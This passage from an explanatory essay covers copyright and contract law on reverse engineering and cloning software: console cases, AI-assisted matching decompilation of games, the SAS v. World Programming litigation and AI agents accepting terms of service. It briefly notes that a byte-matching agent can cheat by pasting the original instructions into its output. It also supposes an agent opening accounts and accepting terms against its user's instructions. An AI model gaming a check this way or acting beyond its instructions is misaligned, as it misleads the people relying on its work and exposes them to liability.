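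Copyright law doesn't require a clean room. NEC won without having used one for the chips it sold, and Altai won although the courts assumed it had access to the original code. A clean room doesn't guarantee a win either. The specification can pass protected expression to the second team, as it would if it included the full nickname list, or someone on that team may have seen the original. It was sensible for Phoenix to offer insurance with a BIOS written so carefully.

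The procedure assumes that the second team remembers none of the original code, and that the company can check this. Both assumptions were reasonable in the 1980s. Programmers usually knew whether they had read IBM's manual, and Phoenix could reduce the risk further by choosing someone with no Intel experience. Williams still failed to discover that Arney, in the next office, was copying code, but once he knew, he could replace Arney with eight programmers who had no connection with the copied code. A company can't separate an AI model from its training in that way, and it usually has no list of the programs the model was trained on.

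## Sega, Sony and the AI decompilation of games: copying code to study it

A clean room starts with somebody who reads the original code. Compaq found IBM's code in a manual, but most companies give customers only the binary, and nobody can study a binary closely without copying it. Those copies infringe copyright unless the copier has a defense. American appeals courts developed that defense in three cases about game consoles, two in 1992 and one in 2000. In 2026, hobbyists are using AI agents to decompile whole games in a way those cases probably don't protect.

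### Why reading a binary means copying it

To read a binary, an engineer runs it through a decompiler or a disassembler, a simpler tool that translates the ones and zeros into the processor's individual instructions. Judges often use the two words interchangeably. Either tool produces a file that is a copy of the program in another form. An engineer could translate the program by hand, but would still have to write the result down, because nobody can remember millions of ones and zeros.

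Lawyers call this intermediate copying, because it happens while a company is developing a product and the copied code may never appear in the product itself. The game company Accolade had copied Sega's games in this way, and it argued that it hardly needed a defense. In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc.*, Judge Reinhardt (1992) rejected three versions of that argument for the Ninth Circuit:

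- Accolade claimed that the copies were lawful unless its finished games resembled Sega's. The Copyright Act makes no exception for copies at an early stage.
- It claimed that copying was lawful whenever it was needed to reach a program's ideas, which copyright leaves free. That would have given binaries less than the full protection that Congress intended.
- It relied on section 117 of the Act, which lets the owner of a copy load a program into a computer in order to use it. The section doesn't cover translating the program and printing out the result.

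Section 117 helps explain why black-box study is safer. Running a program copies it into the computer's memory, but the section allows the owner of a copy to do that. White-box study involves further copies, and Accolade's only remaining defense for those was fair use.

### What Accolade and Connectix copied

Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console. It considered taking a license but decided against it because Sega insisted on being the exclusive manufacturer of Accolade's games. Accolade then bought a console and three game cartridges, wired a decompiler into the console and printed out the code. Its engineers looked for what the three games had in common and tested what happened when they changed the code. They recorded the console's requirements in a manual that, by their account, contained none of Sega's code. Accolade used the manual mostly to adapt games it had already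 developed for other computers.

One small piece of Sega's code did reach the finished games. A new version of the console ran a cartridge only if the letters S-E-G-A were in the right place, so Accolade added a standard file of 20 to 25 bytes to every game. The games ranged from 500,000 to 1.5 million bytes. In one, *Onslaught*, a programmer apparently put the code in the wrong place, and the game didn't work on the new console.

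Connectix competed with Sony much more directly. Its Virtual Game Station let people play PlayStation games on a Macintosh without owning a PlayStation. To make it, Connectix had to imitate the console's hardware in software and write its own version of the BIOS. Its engineers copied Sony's BIOS from a chip in a console they had bought, then ran it on their imitation hardware and used a debugging program to observe the signals between the two. When they couldn't learn enough this way, they disassembled parts of the BIOS.

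The work took about six months. Connectix asked Sony for technical help partway through, and Sony declined. Judge Canby (2000) wrote in *Sony Computer Entertainment Inc. v. Connectix Corp.* that the finished product contained none of Sony's code.

Accolade and Connectix both lost in the trial court, which ordered them to stop selling their products. The Ninth Circuit reversed both orders.

### The four factors

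The purpose of the copying was a difficult point for Accolade and Connectix because both copied for commercial gain. Reinhardt gave more weight to Accolade's immediate reason for copying, which was to find out what the console required. Accolade had also done its own creative work, and the public got more games. By the time of the Sony case, the Supreme Court had rejected the presumption that commercial copying is unfair. Canby called the Virtual Game Station "modestly transformative" because it let people play the games on a new kind of machine and because Connectix had written entirely new code. The trial judge had objected that Connectix used Sony's BIOS as a working tool as well as studying it. Canby thought that distinction artificial, since engineers learn how a program works by trying things out.

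The nature of the work mattered more. Anyone who reads an accounting textbook can see the system it describes, but the methods in a binary often can't be seen until someone disassembles it. If copyright prohibited disassembly, the owner would get a monopoly on those methods without meeting the stricter requirements for a patent. Both judges therefore gave the programs less protection than an ordinary literary work gets.

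The amount of code copied counted against both companies. Accolade had disassembled entire games, and Connectix had repeatedly copied the whole BIOS. The judges gave this little weight because Accolade's products contained hardly any of Sega's code and Connectix's contained none of Sony's.

The remaining issue was the effect on the market. The trial judge in the Sega case had found that Sega probably lost sales, but Reinhardt considered the loss minor because people buy more than one game. A football fan might well buy both Accolade's *Mike Ditka Power Football* and Sega's *Joe Montana Football*. This reasoning could not help Connectix, because few people need two ways to play the same PlayStation game. Canby accepted that Sony might lose console sales and profits, but held that this did not defeat fair use, because Connectix was a legitimate competitor with its own product and copyright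 gave Sony no monopoly over the machines that play its games.

Canby's answer matters most for companies that face cheap clones. Courts also ask what would happen to the market if everybody did what the defendant did. In 2000 that was fairly hypothetical, because few companies could do what Connectix had done. With AI it is realistic, and a software company could lose most of its customers to ten rivals instead of a few to one. But Canby disregarded Sony's loss because it came from competition over things copyright doesn't protect, and that reason applies however many competitors there are. Sega had also complained that Accolade was free-riding on its investment, but Reinhardt rejected this, as Walker had rejected a similar argument in Altai.

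### When disassembly is necessary

Under Reinhardt's rule, disassembly must be the only way to reach the unprotected parts of a program, and the person doing it must have a legitimate reason. The trial judge had suggested that Accolade could have used a clean room. Reinhardt pointed out that a clean room needs a specification, which Accolade could get only by disassembling the games.

Sony argued that Connectix failed the first condition because its engineers had made more copies than necessary. It said they could have disassembled the whole BIOS at the start and then worked with their own version. Canby replied that only the method has to be necessary, not each copy. The engineers had made most of the copies by restarting their computers, and he did not want the outcome to depend on whether they left them on overnight.

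AI could make the first condition harder to meet. Reinhardt observed that people can often learn what a program does from the screen, and in those cases probably don't need the code. An agent can likewise work out the customer-sorting program's rules by running it, so a rival who decompiled it would struggle to show that there was no other way to learn them. As agents improve at black-box study, fewer programs will require white-box study.

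It is also uncertain whether a straightforward clone meets the second condition. Accolade and Connectix both wanted their products to work with another company's. The U.S. Copyright Office reviewed the cases and concluded, in a report quoted by the technology policy blog Project DISCO, that intermediate copying to create interoperable products is usually fair use. A rival who decompiles the sorting program only to sell a cheaper one doesn't have that purpose. It is an open question whether a court would accept competition alone as a legitimate reason.

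### Atari v. Nintendo: a copy obtained by a lie

A program called 10NES kept Nintendo's game console from running a cartridge unless a chip in the cartridge sent the right signals. Atari tried to break this lock in 1986 by monitoring the signals, and then by peeling the chips with chemicals and reading the code under a microscope. Neither attempt worked, and Atari took a license that limited it to five new games a year.

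In early 1988, Atari's lawyer asked the Copyright Office for its copy of the 10NES source code. The lawyer falsely stated that Nintendo was suing Atari and that Atari needed the code for its defense. Atari used the source code to correct mistakes in what it had read from the chips, and then wrote its own program, Rabbit, which opened the lock.

In *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc.*, Judge Rader (1992) upheld an order against Atari. He thought Atari's work on chips it lawfully possessed was fair use, even though it had copied the code from them. But he held that only someone with an authorized copy can claim fair use, so the defense did not cover the copy from the Copyright Office or anything Atari made from it.

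Atari's finished program, Rabbit, also contained evidence of copying. It included equivalents of instructions that Nintendo had deleted from 10NES in 1987. It also copied a feature that shut the chip down after an error, which it didn't need to open the lock. Atari argued that future consoles might require these things, but the courts rejected this speculation as a justification.

An improper copy does not always defeat the defense. A Connectix engineer had downloaded Sony's BIOS from the internet to test a disassembler, and the team used this copy briefly before noticing it was the Japanese version. Canby found that it had played little or no part in the product. He held that even if the download was illegal, Sony could seek damages but could not stop sales of the Virtual Game Station. A company whose agent comes across leaked source code would therefore need to show how little the agent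 used it, which is another reason to keep complete records.

### Locked programs and the European rule

Fair use excuses the copying, but a company that breaks a technical lock to reach the code can also violate anti-circumvention law. Section 1201(f) of the U.S. Code's copyright title makes an exception for interoperability, which means the ability of programs to exchange information and use it. A person may break the lock on part of a program if:

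- they have lawfully obtained the right to use a copy;
- their sole purpose is to find out what an independently created program needs in order to work with other programs;
- the information was not already readily available to them;
- their study does not itself infringe copyright.

They may pass on what they learn, but only to help others achieve interoperability. According to Project DISCO, the Copyright Office believes Congress was writing part of the Accolade result into law, although the Office concedes that the wording is ambiguous.

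The European Union has no general fair use defense, so the equivalent rule, Article 6 of its Software Directive, has to cover the copying as well. A lawful user may decompile a program without permission if this is indispensable for making an independently created program work with others. The information must not be readily available already, and the user may decompile only the parts they need. They may not use the results for anything except interoperability, or to develop, produce or market a program "substantially similar in its expression". A license term that takes these rights away has no effect. (A separate rule lets lawful users observe a program while it runs.)

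The final restriction concerns expression, so a European company may use what it learns in a compatible product that competes with the original. The restriction on the purpose of decompiling is a greater obstacle to cloning. Suppose the customer-sorting program saves its files in an undocumented format. A rival could decompile the part that writes those files so that its own program can open them. Neither the American exception nor the European one would let the rival examine the rules for merging customers merely to match their quality.

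### Matching decompilation

Hobbyists have decompiled video games for years to fix them, move them to new machines, find glitches or understand them. The most demanding form is matching decompilation, which aims to write source code that compiles to the same binary as the original game, byte for byte. gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* lists *Super Mario 64* among the games that hobbyists have completely matched.

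The hobbyist works through the game roughly one function at a time, reading the processor's instructions, working out what they do, writing a version in C and compiling it with the same compiler and settings that the game's developers used. The hobbyist then keeps trying variations until every byte matches the original. A function can behave correctly and still not match. In C, "balance > 0" and "balance >= 1" mean the same thing for a whole number, but an old compiler may turn them into different instructions.

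This suits AI agents well because a computer can compare two sets of bytes instantly, so an agent can always check whether it has succeeded and keep trying without human help. The check is also stricter than those in ProgramBench and MirrorCode, which run a clone on a limited number of inputs. If the whole binary matches, the two programs must behave identically on every input.

But the check doesn't test whether the code is readable. Simon Willison quotes a hobbyist's view that a good match should look like something a programmer of the period could plausibly have written. An agent that only tries to match the bytes can cheat, for example by pasting the original instructions into the new file. In *'The Community Aspect of Decompilation Has Been Broken'*, Moyse (2026) quotes a site operator who found that earlier AI results needed a lot of human cleanup for reasons like this.

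The agents have improved quickly. Willison described in December 2025 how switching to Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had greatly sped up that hobbyist's project. The gambiconf project, which also uses Claude Code, has matched 51% of the code of a 2001 Game Boy Advance game, with help from two other people. The agent also found a hidden joke or message in the game that had gone unnoticed for 25 years.

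### Why decomp.dev closed its index

The website decomp.dev had displayed the progress of these projects since 2024. On 15 October 2026 its operator, Luke Street, who uses the name Encounter, announced that he was winding it down. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes him as writing that AI had "broken" the community aspect of decompilation. Street closed the public index. Kicevski (2026), in *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*, explains that the site takes no new projects but keeps the pages and historical data of existing ones.

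Street did not object to AI as such. He thought that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could speed up the work significantly if people guided them and reviewed the code. His complaints were about what people did with them:

- They took unfinished projects that volunteers had shared openly, completed them with AI and contributed almost nothing back.
- They rushed out barely working PC versions of games while the volunteers were still decompiling them.
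- They treated the site's progress bars as a contest. Street had meant the bars to encourage volunteers at a time when every fraction of a percent took real effort.

He also felt that people were forgetting the purpose of the work, which he saw as research into how the games were made. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) reports his annoyance that "decomp" had come to mean any PC version of an old game. Many quickly made PC versions come from static recompilation, which translates a game's existing code to run on a PC without making it readable. Street could not police hundreds of projects alone in his spare time.

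None of these are legal reasons, although he mentioned that some projects avoid AI for legal or ethical reasons. The volunteers lost the credit and enjoyment of finishing a difficult job first, which copyright would not have given them.

### Whether matched code infringes

VGC describes game decompilations as "technically legal" because the developers use no leaked material or copyrighted assets, and players must supply their own legally obtained copy of the game. That is a good reason to think a project doesn't infringe the copyright in a game's pictures and music. But copyright separately protects the game's code, which a matching decompilation reproduces.

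The hobbyists' best argument is that they write the source code themselves. *decomp dev*, a post on the forum Tildes, describes all of it as written from scratch. The hobbyists have usually never seen the developers' source code, and the comments and most of the names in the new version are their own. But copyright covers the binary as well as the source code, and compiling a finished project reproduces the original binary. The hobbyists can't claim independent creation either, because they worked from the original and tested each function against it.

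A court would very probably treat the matched source code as a derivative work, like a translation, and the compiled program as an ordinary copy. Altai's filtration step might exclude some short functions whose form the hardware largely determined, but it is unlikely to exclude everything in a large game. Static recompilation is even harder to defend because a tool translates the original instructions mechanically.

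The Sega and Sony decisions offer little help to a hobbyist who posts matched code online, because the hobbyist is distributing the copy itself. In both cases the court excused copies that stayed inside the company. The games Accolade sold contained at most 25 bytes of Sega's code, and the product Connectix sold contained none of Sony's. Rader warned in the Atari case that fair use covers only the copying needed to understand a program and does not excuse taking its protected expression.

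Fair use is still possible, particularly for someone who studies an old game without making money from it. That claim is weaker if the publisher still sells the game and the matched code leads to a free PC version. Matched code that nobody published would be easier to defend. If an agent decompiled a game to learn how it communicated with a console, and a second team received only a description of the results, the matched code would serve the same purpose as Accolade's printouts.

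In 2021 Take-Two, the publisher of the *Grand Theft Auto* series, had GitHub take down reconstructed code for two of its games, and later that year it sued the programmers. A publisher that tolerated a few slow volunteer projects may be less tolerant when anyone with an AI subscription can start one.

### Apple's abandoned routers

The same skills can help people keep using things they have already bought. Apple no longer makes its AirPort routers. They still function, but AirPort Utility, the program owners need to change the routers' settings, may not work on the 2026 versions of Apple's operating systems. In *You Bought It, They Bricked It*, Humphries used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to build a replacement for the program.

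Codex first tried to reconstruct the program from its binary. This was inefficient because the code for even a single button was mixed with large amounts of Apple's graphics code. Humphries then operated the program by hand while recording the screen and the messages the program exchanged with the router, and Codex worked out which action produced which message. The messages were encrypted, so Codex had to examine the binary to learn how the encryption worked, but otherwise it relied almost entirely on observation.

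The replacement works with the six router models that Humphries tested. Making it work took about 870 rounds of comparing its messages with those of Apple's program, and the comparisons sometimes missed differences. For example, the replacement once sent the correct settings in three batches, while Apple's program sent them in one. Codex classified the two as equivalent, but the router rejected the three batches.

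Humphries estimates that repeating the work with the same method would take four to five days of human effort, compared with months by hand. Neither figure comes from a timed trial, and the original project needed extensive human judgment and billions of tokens (pieces of text that a model reads and writes). But even if the estimate is several times too low, an enthusiast could now do this for a product that no company would find worth the expense.

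This project fits the legal rules far better than the game decompilations do. Its purpose is compatibility with a device that people own, and Apple has no router sales to lose. After the first attempt failed, Codex examined the binary only where observation wasn't enough. The encryption details also weren't publicly available, which section 1201(f) and Article 6 both require. The replacement's screens might cause some trouble because Codex modeled them on Apple's, but Codex could change them without affecting how the program works.

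Humphries wants manufacturers to make such work unnecessary by giving owners a way to run their devices locally when support ends. Some devices will need that help however good the agents become, because they accept only commands that carry the manufacturer's secret key. Even if an agent works out what the commands are, the device will reject them without the key.

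## SAS Institute v. World Programming: a clone built from observed behavior

World Programming Limited (WPL), a British company with a single product, built a commercial behavioral clone of SAS Institute's software without decompiling it. WPL's programmers read the SAS manuals, ran a licensed copy of the software and adjusted their own program until the results matched, which is roughly how the agents in MirrorCode work. SAS Institute, based in North Carolina, sued in 2009, and the litigation lasted until 2023. WPL won almost every copyright claim that a court decided, but it ended up owing $79 million because it had clicked "Yes" on a license that banned reverse engineering.

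### How WPL built the clone

SAS Institute sells the SAS System, a set of programs for statistical analysis. Customers write their own scripts for it in the SAS programming language. In *Sas Institute Inc. v World Programming Ltd*, the English trial judge, Arnold (2013), found that customers had written thousands of these scripts, some of which had taken many years of labor. Only SAS's software could run them, so a customer who wanted to switch suppliers had to rewrite them in a different language.

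WPL saw that these customers might pay for a second program that ran their scripts unchanged. With minor exceptions, its World Programming System gives the same output as SAS's software for the same input.

According to the English appeal judgment, a WPL programmer would usually read the part of a SAS manual that covered a feature, write code for it, and then write the matching part of WPL's own manual. SAS's manuals covered what the software did at length but contained almost nothing about how it worked internally. To fill the gaps, WPL bought 12 copies of the SAS Learning Edition between 2003 and 2009, a cheap version for students that could process only a limited amount of data.

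The programmers ran scripts through both programs and changed WPL's wherever the outputs differed. Until November 2009, WPL had testing software that automated these comparisons. The programmers also used the Learning Edition to compare speeds and to work out the format of a data file. They wrote the clone in Java and later translated it into C++. WPL's expert compared parts of the two companies' source code and found them very different.

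### The European Court of Justice

To decide the case, the English High Court needed to know what the EU's Software Directive protected, so it asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *SAS Institute v WPL* (2012), that court held that copyright in a program does not cover its functionality, its programming language or the format of its data files. The judges reasoned that if copyright covered functionality, companies could monopolize ideas and hold back technical progress.

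The court added that WPL might have infringed if it had obtained the part of SAS's code that handled the language or the file formats and used it to write something similar. It also left open the possibility that a language or file format could be protected as a work in its own right under the EU's general copyright directive, if it was its author's own intellectual creation.

SAS also relied on its license, which allowed customers to use the Learning Edition only for "non-production purposes". But Article 5(3) of the Software Directive gives anyone entitled to use a copy of a program the right to observe, study and test how it functions while running it, and Article 9 voids any contract term that takes this right away. The judges reasoned that because the license let WPL run the Learning Edition, WPL could run it to learn how SAS's software behaved, even though the license forbade that purpose.

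When exercising this right, the customer must stay within the acts that the license permits, such as loading and running the program, and must not infringe the copyright. Decompilation still falls under the stricter rule in Article 6.

### The English courts

The parties disagreed about what the European court had decided. In *SAS Institute Inc v World Programming Ltd*, Lord Justice Lewison (2013), writing for the Court of Appeal, complained that the European court's judgment was "disappointingly compressed, if not obscure", but dismissed SAS's appeal.

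SAS had by now dropped its claim that the clone infringed the copyright in the SAS program, and argued instead that WPL had copied the SAS manuals into the clone. For example, statisticians have published at least ten ways to calculate percentiles. SAS had chosen to offer five, and WPL offered the same five. SAS correctly said that this selection had taken skill and judgment.

Lewison held that copyright does not protect choices about a program's functionality. What a program does and how it responds to a given input are ideas, however much effort went into choosing them. The copyright in a manual protects its description of the calculations, but WPL's program only carried them out. SAS therefore could not use its copyright in the manuals to protect functionality that its copyright in the program did not cover.

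WPL did lose on one point. The trial judge found that WPL's user manual reproduced some language from SAS's manuals, although WPL had a policy against copying them. WPL withdrew the manual and planned to write a new one. An AI agent could easily make the same mistake, because the help text it writes for a clone may stay close to the documentation it has just read.

The customer-sorting program's list of nicknames might be protected in Europe as a database. EU law protects databases separately from programs, through copyright if the selection is creative and through a special right if the maker invested substantially in collecting the data. An owner in Europe would probably do better to argue that the list is a database than that it is part of the program's behavior.

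### Sony v. Datel: data in a running program

In 2024 the European court considered whether the Software Directive protects the data that a program creates while it runs. Datel sold add-ons for Sony's PSP handheld game console. One let players of the racing game *MotorStorm: Arctic Edge* use the turbo boost without the usual limits. It changed only the values that the running game kept in the console's memory, not the game's code.

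In *Sony v. Datel*, the court held that the directive does not protect the content of such variables, as long as nobody could use it to reproduce the program.

This makes it somewhat safer to study a program as it runs. The sorting program, for example, might keep in memory the two surnames it is comparing and the number of duplicates it has found. An agent with a debugging tool could read those values and learn more than the screen shows. Under *Datel*, copyright does not protect the values, but it does protect the code next to them in memory. Datel had not built a competing game, so the court did not consider whether someone may use such data to write a clone.

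### The Fourth Circuit: the price of clicking "Yes"

SAS also sued in North Carolina for copyright infringement, breach of contract, fraud and unfair trade practices. The trial court ruled for WPL on copyright in the SAS System but for SAS on breach of the license. Judge Wilkinson, writing for the Fourth Circuit, upheld the contract ruling in *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited* (2017).

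The license said that the customer could not "reverse assemble, reverse engineer, or decompile" the software. WPL argued that reverse engineering meant getting at the source code, which it had never done. Wilkinson instead used the dictionary definition, which is studying a product to learn how it works, typically in order to make a similar one. He added that WPL's reading would make "reverse engineer" redundant, because the license already banned reverse assembling and decompiling. He therefore concluded that WPL had broken the license by observing what the program did.

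He found that WPL committed a second breach by using the Learning Edition to develop a commercial product. WPL argued that programmers use "production" to mean the live systems that run a business, not the systems used to write and test software. That usage is common, but Wilkinson saw no sign that the parties had intended a technical meaning, and SAS had marketed the product to students.

A jury awarded SAS $26,376,635 in damages. An expert for SAS had estimated the company's lost profits up to the trial at $13.5 million, so nearly half of the award was for future losses. The jury also found that WPL had obtained the licenses by fraud and had engaged in unfair trade practices. North Carolina law triples damages for such practices, which brought the total to $79,129,905.

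SAS also wanted an injunction, but Wilkinson refused it. SAS had already received damages for its future losses, and an injunction would probably have ruined WPL. It would also have forced WPL's American customers, who had done nothing wrong, to spend time and money replacing the software. Because the injunction was all SAS wanted from its copyright claim, he declared the claim moot and set aside the trial court's ruling on it. The Fourth Circuit therefore did not decide whether the clone infringed American copyright.

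### Why the two systems disagreed

Both cases concerned the same conduct by WPL under the same license. North Carolina law governed the license, although the English case proceeded on the basis that English law was no different. The English courts reached the opposite result because the directive overrides the contract. Wilkinson acknowledged the conflict, writing that the directive had no equivalent in North Carolina, whose courts give more weight to the "sanctity of contract".

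The European rule prevents a company from using a license to regain what copyright law denies it. American law, as Wilkinson applied it, lets two parties agree that one of them will give up a freedom that the public keeps. Such an agreement is easier to defend when the parties negotiate it, but the Learning Edition's customers could only click "Yes" or "No". Lewison observed this when he resolved his doubts about the wording in WPL's favor.

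English courts then refused to enforce the American judgment. They found that enforcement would be an abuse of process, that it would be contrary to public policy, and that a 1980 British statute prohibited it, according to GAVC Law's *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2020). That statute bars the enforcement of foreign judgments for multiplied damages. In March 2020 the Fourth Circuit upheld two injunctions that protected the American judgment against the British proceedings, according to AIPLA's *SAS $79 Million Win Shielded From UK Ruling by Fourth Circuit* (2020).

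By May 2020, SAS had collected only $8.2 million (O'Neill, 2020). The rest came after the American software company Altair bought WPL in 2021. Altair says that it paid the judgment in full, and that in March 2022 the North Carolina court lifted an order barring WPL from licensing its software to new American customers. Altair has since sold the clone as Altair SLC. A company that loses a case like this can therefore keep its product if it or a buyer can pay the damages.

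### The Federal Circuit: naming what is protected

SAS sued WPL again in 2018, this time in Texas, for copyright and patent infringement. It later dropped the patent claims and any claim that WPL had copied its code. The remaining copyright claim covered the vocabulary and syntax that customers use to write scripts, which SAS called its "Input Formats", and the results the software produces from customers' data, which it called its "Output Designs".

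The trial judge held a special hearing before any jury trial to find out which of these elements copyright protected. He divided the burden of proof into steps:

1. The owner shows that it has a valid copyright and that the defendant did copy from the work.
2. The defendant produces evidence that copyright does not protect the copied material, and explains why.
3. The owner must then identify exactly which parts are protected.

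SAS passed the first step with its copyright registrations. WPL then showed that a 1976 version of SAS's software was in the public domain and that many elements of the current software were identical or nearly identical to it. WPL also argued that anyone was free to use the SAS language, and its expert listed mathematical methods, facts, conventional tables and graphs, and other unprotected material. At the third step, SAS refused to separate the protected elements from the rest and insisted only that its choices were creative. The judge excluded SAS's expert for the same failure and dismissed the case.

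In *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited* (2023), the Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal by two votes to one. Judge Reyna wrote for the majority that a copyright owner cannot win by calling elements of its program creative or by showing that other choices existed. If the defendant has produced persuasive evidence against protection, the owner must carry out the filtration step from the Altai case.

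Judge Newman dissented, arguing that registration creates a presumption in the owner's favor, which puts the burden on the defendant, and that even unprotected elements can form a protected whole if someone selects and arranges them creatively. She noted that WPL had copied decades of later improvements as well as the 1976 version, and that WPL's own expert had admitted that all the input formats he examined had changed since 1976. She also objected that the trial judge had excluded SAS's only technical expert and then treated WPL's evidence as unanswered.

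Newman's point about selection and arrangement is serious, and the majority mostly avoided it by saying that SAS had offered no evidence on it. But she overstated the ruling when she said the court had held SAS's programs uncopyrightable. Copyright still protected the code, which WPL hadn't copied. The law professor Crouch (2023) called the decision controversial in *Federal Circuit Narrows Scope for Copyrighting Software Function*.

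The ruling doesn't establish that every element SAS claimed was free to copy, since SAS lost largely because it refused to specify which elements were protected. The owner of the sorting program would be wise to claim only its selection of nicknames. The decision also has limited authority. The Federal Circuit heard the appeal because the case had begun with patent claims, and it applied Fifth Circuit copyright law, which other courts need not follow.

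### Can an American license ban reverse engineering?

The best American argument against a license like SAS's is preemption, which Wilkinson's opinion does not discuss. Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts, or overrides, state laws that create rights equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. A defendant can therefore argue that a ban on studying a program's behavior is an attempt to extend copyright by private agreement, and that a court should not enforce it.

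Courts have usually rejected this argument in software cases. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit reasoned that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, unlike copyright, which binds everyone. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit upheld an award of about $3.8 million for breach of contract against a company that had reverse engineered a competitor's add-on for design software. The license that came with the add-on prohibited reverse engineering. Judge Dyk, dissenting in part, warned that publishers could abolish fair use for all their customers by attaching the same notice to every copy.

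The Eighth Circuit took the same side in *Davidson v. Jung* (2005). Volunteers had written a free replacement for Battle.net, the service that let people play Blizzard's games against each other online. They had clicked to accept Blizzard's terms, which prohibited reverse engineering. The court enforced the terms and held that the volunteers had given up any fair use right to reverse engineer. It also found that they had broken anti-circumvention law because their server did not check whether players had a genuine copy of the game.

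Other courts have found preemption. In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), the Fifth Circuit refused to enforce a license term against decompiling and disassembling a program, holding that the Louisiana statute authorizing such terms conflicted with the Copyright Act. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a lyrics website accused Google of breaking the site's terms by copying lyrics from it. The Second Circuit held that copyright law preempted the claim because it was really about copying. A federal court in California reached a similar result in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), on terms that restricted the automated collection of public posts.

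These two lines of cases can be partly reconciled. Genius and X were trying to control material whose copyright mostly belonged to other people, and Louisiana had passed a law to help software companies. A clone maker could argue that a program's behavior is like the lyrics, since the company that wants to control it has no copyright in it. The analogy is fair, but the facts of *Bowers* and *Davidson* are closer to a clone maker's, so a company that has accepted a ban on reverse engineering should expect most American courts to enforce it.

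A ban does not bind people who never accepted it. Many websites only link to their terms at the bottom of the page. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit held that such a link does not bind a visitor who had no actual knowledge of the terms and did nothing to show agreement. An AI agent complicates this rule because it may read the whole page, including the link that a person would overlook. A record that the agent opened the terms would help the website's owner argue that the agent's user had notice.

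### When an AI agent accepts the terms

Suppose the customer-sorting program becomes a subscription service whose terms prohibit reverse engineering and any use of the service to develop a competing product. A rival company tells its AI agent to study the service and write a cheaper version. The agent opens an account, ticks the box to accept the terms, uploads thousands of test names and writes the clone.

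The AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be a party to the contract. The closest issue in the SAS litigation was who became the "Customer" when a WPL employee clicked "Yes". SAS said only that employee did, which would have made every other employee's use unauthorized. Lewison held that the employee had clicked on behalf of WPL, which had paid for the software. He thought it obvious that only a human being could click the button, but his reasoning doesn't depend on that. By the same reasoning, the rival is the customer when its agent clicks, because the rival wanted the account and paid for it.

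American statutes support the same conclusion. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract can be valid even if an "electronic agent" helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person being bound. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. The rival would have a better argument if it had told the agent not to open accounts or accept terms and the agent had disobeyed. Even then, the owner would reply that the rival chose the agent, gave it a payment card and kept the clone.

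The rival is also the party that broke the contract, since the agent was carrying out its instructions. The AI lab that supplied the model made no promise to the service's owner, and its own terms of use are a separate contract with the rival. If the rival had already told the agent to build a competing product when it accepted the service's terms, the owner could use the record of that instruction as evidence that the rival never intended to keep its promise, which is the kind of fraud claim WPL lost on.

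The right to observe may not protect a European rival. Article 5(3) gives that right to a person entitled to use a *copy* of a program. WPL had copies of the Learning Edition on its own computers, but a subscriber to an online service may receive only the results, while the program stays on the owner's server. If Article 5(3) doesn't apply, there is no basis under Article 9 for voiding the ban. The European court reasoned similarly in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), holding that when the Database Directive doesn't protect a database, the directive's rights for users don't limit the owner's contracts.

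The size of the damages would depend on how much the breach helped the rival. In North Carolina, SAS's expert testified about whether and when WPL could have developed its program without the Learning Edition. The sorting service's owner would face the same issue. If the agent could have learned nearly everything from public manuals and demonstration videos, the subscription may have saved the rival only a few days, and the owner's losses would be small. If the agent needed thousands of test runs to find the nicknames, the losses could be much larger than the subscription fee.

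Suppose the rival publishes the clone for anyone to download, and a shop that has never used the original service installs it. The shop has no contract with the owner to breach, and if the clone contains none of the original's protected expression, the shop hasn't infringed copyright either. The owner could try a claim for interference with contract, but that normally requires the defendant to have known of the contract and caused the breach, and the shop installed the clone after the breach. SAS's interference claims against WPL failed in the trial court.

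A company that hires a contractor to accept the license terms and build the clone on its behalf may be bound by the contractor's acceptance, and it may be liable for causing the breach if it knew about the ban. A company with no connection to the contract or the breach can keep using the clone. The owner can still sue the rival that built it, but may struggle to collect. SAS collected most of its $79 million judgment only after a larger company bought WPL, and an individual who builds a clone with an AI subscription is unlikely to be able to pay that much or to have a business that someone would buy.

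## Google v. Oracle: copying a programming interface

WPL's clone could run SAS customers' scripts only because it accepted the same commands as SAS's software. Any clone that has to work with other people's existing programs must likewise copy the original's interface, even if its code is entirely new. American law is unsettled on whether it may do so. In 1995 a federal appeals court held that copyright did not protect a spreadsheet's menu commands. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that Google had made fair use of part of the interface to Java, a programming platform. The Court did not decide whether copyright protects interfaces, though people often describe the ruling as making them free to copy.

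### Lotus v. Borland

Users of the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 chose from 469 commands, such as "Copy" and "Print", arranged in more than 50 menus and submenus. They could also record a series of commands as a macro and run it with one keystroke. Borland released a rival spreadsheet, Quattro, in 1987 after nearly three years of work. Quattro had its own menus, but users could switch to a second set that was virtually identical to Lotus's. Borland copied none of Lotus's code, but it copied the menus so that Lotus users could change programs without learning new commands or rewriting their macros.

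Lotus sued, and the trial judge ruled in its favor. He pointed out that Lotus could have used "Exit" instead of "Quit", or "Ditto" instead of "Copy", so its choice and arrangement of commands counted as expression. Borland then removed the copied menus and kept only a feature that ran Lotus macros. This feature needed just the first letter of each command. The judge held that it also infringed, and he rejected Borland's fair use defense.

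The First Circuit reversed. Stahl (1995) held in *Lotus Development Corporation v. Borland International, Inc.* that the menu was a "method of operation", which section 102(b) excludes from copyright. He took the phrase to mean the way a person operates something, whether a car or a computer. A user who chose "Print" was in effect pressing a button, like "Play" on a video recorder. He found it irrelevant that Lotus could have picked other words, because users had to use the ones it chose to operate the program.

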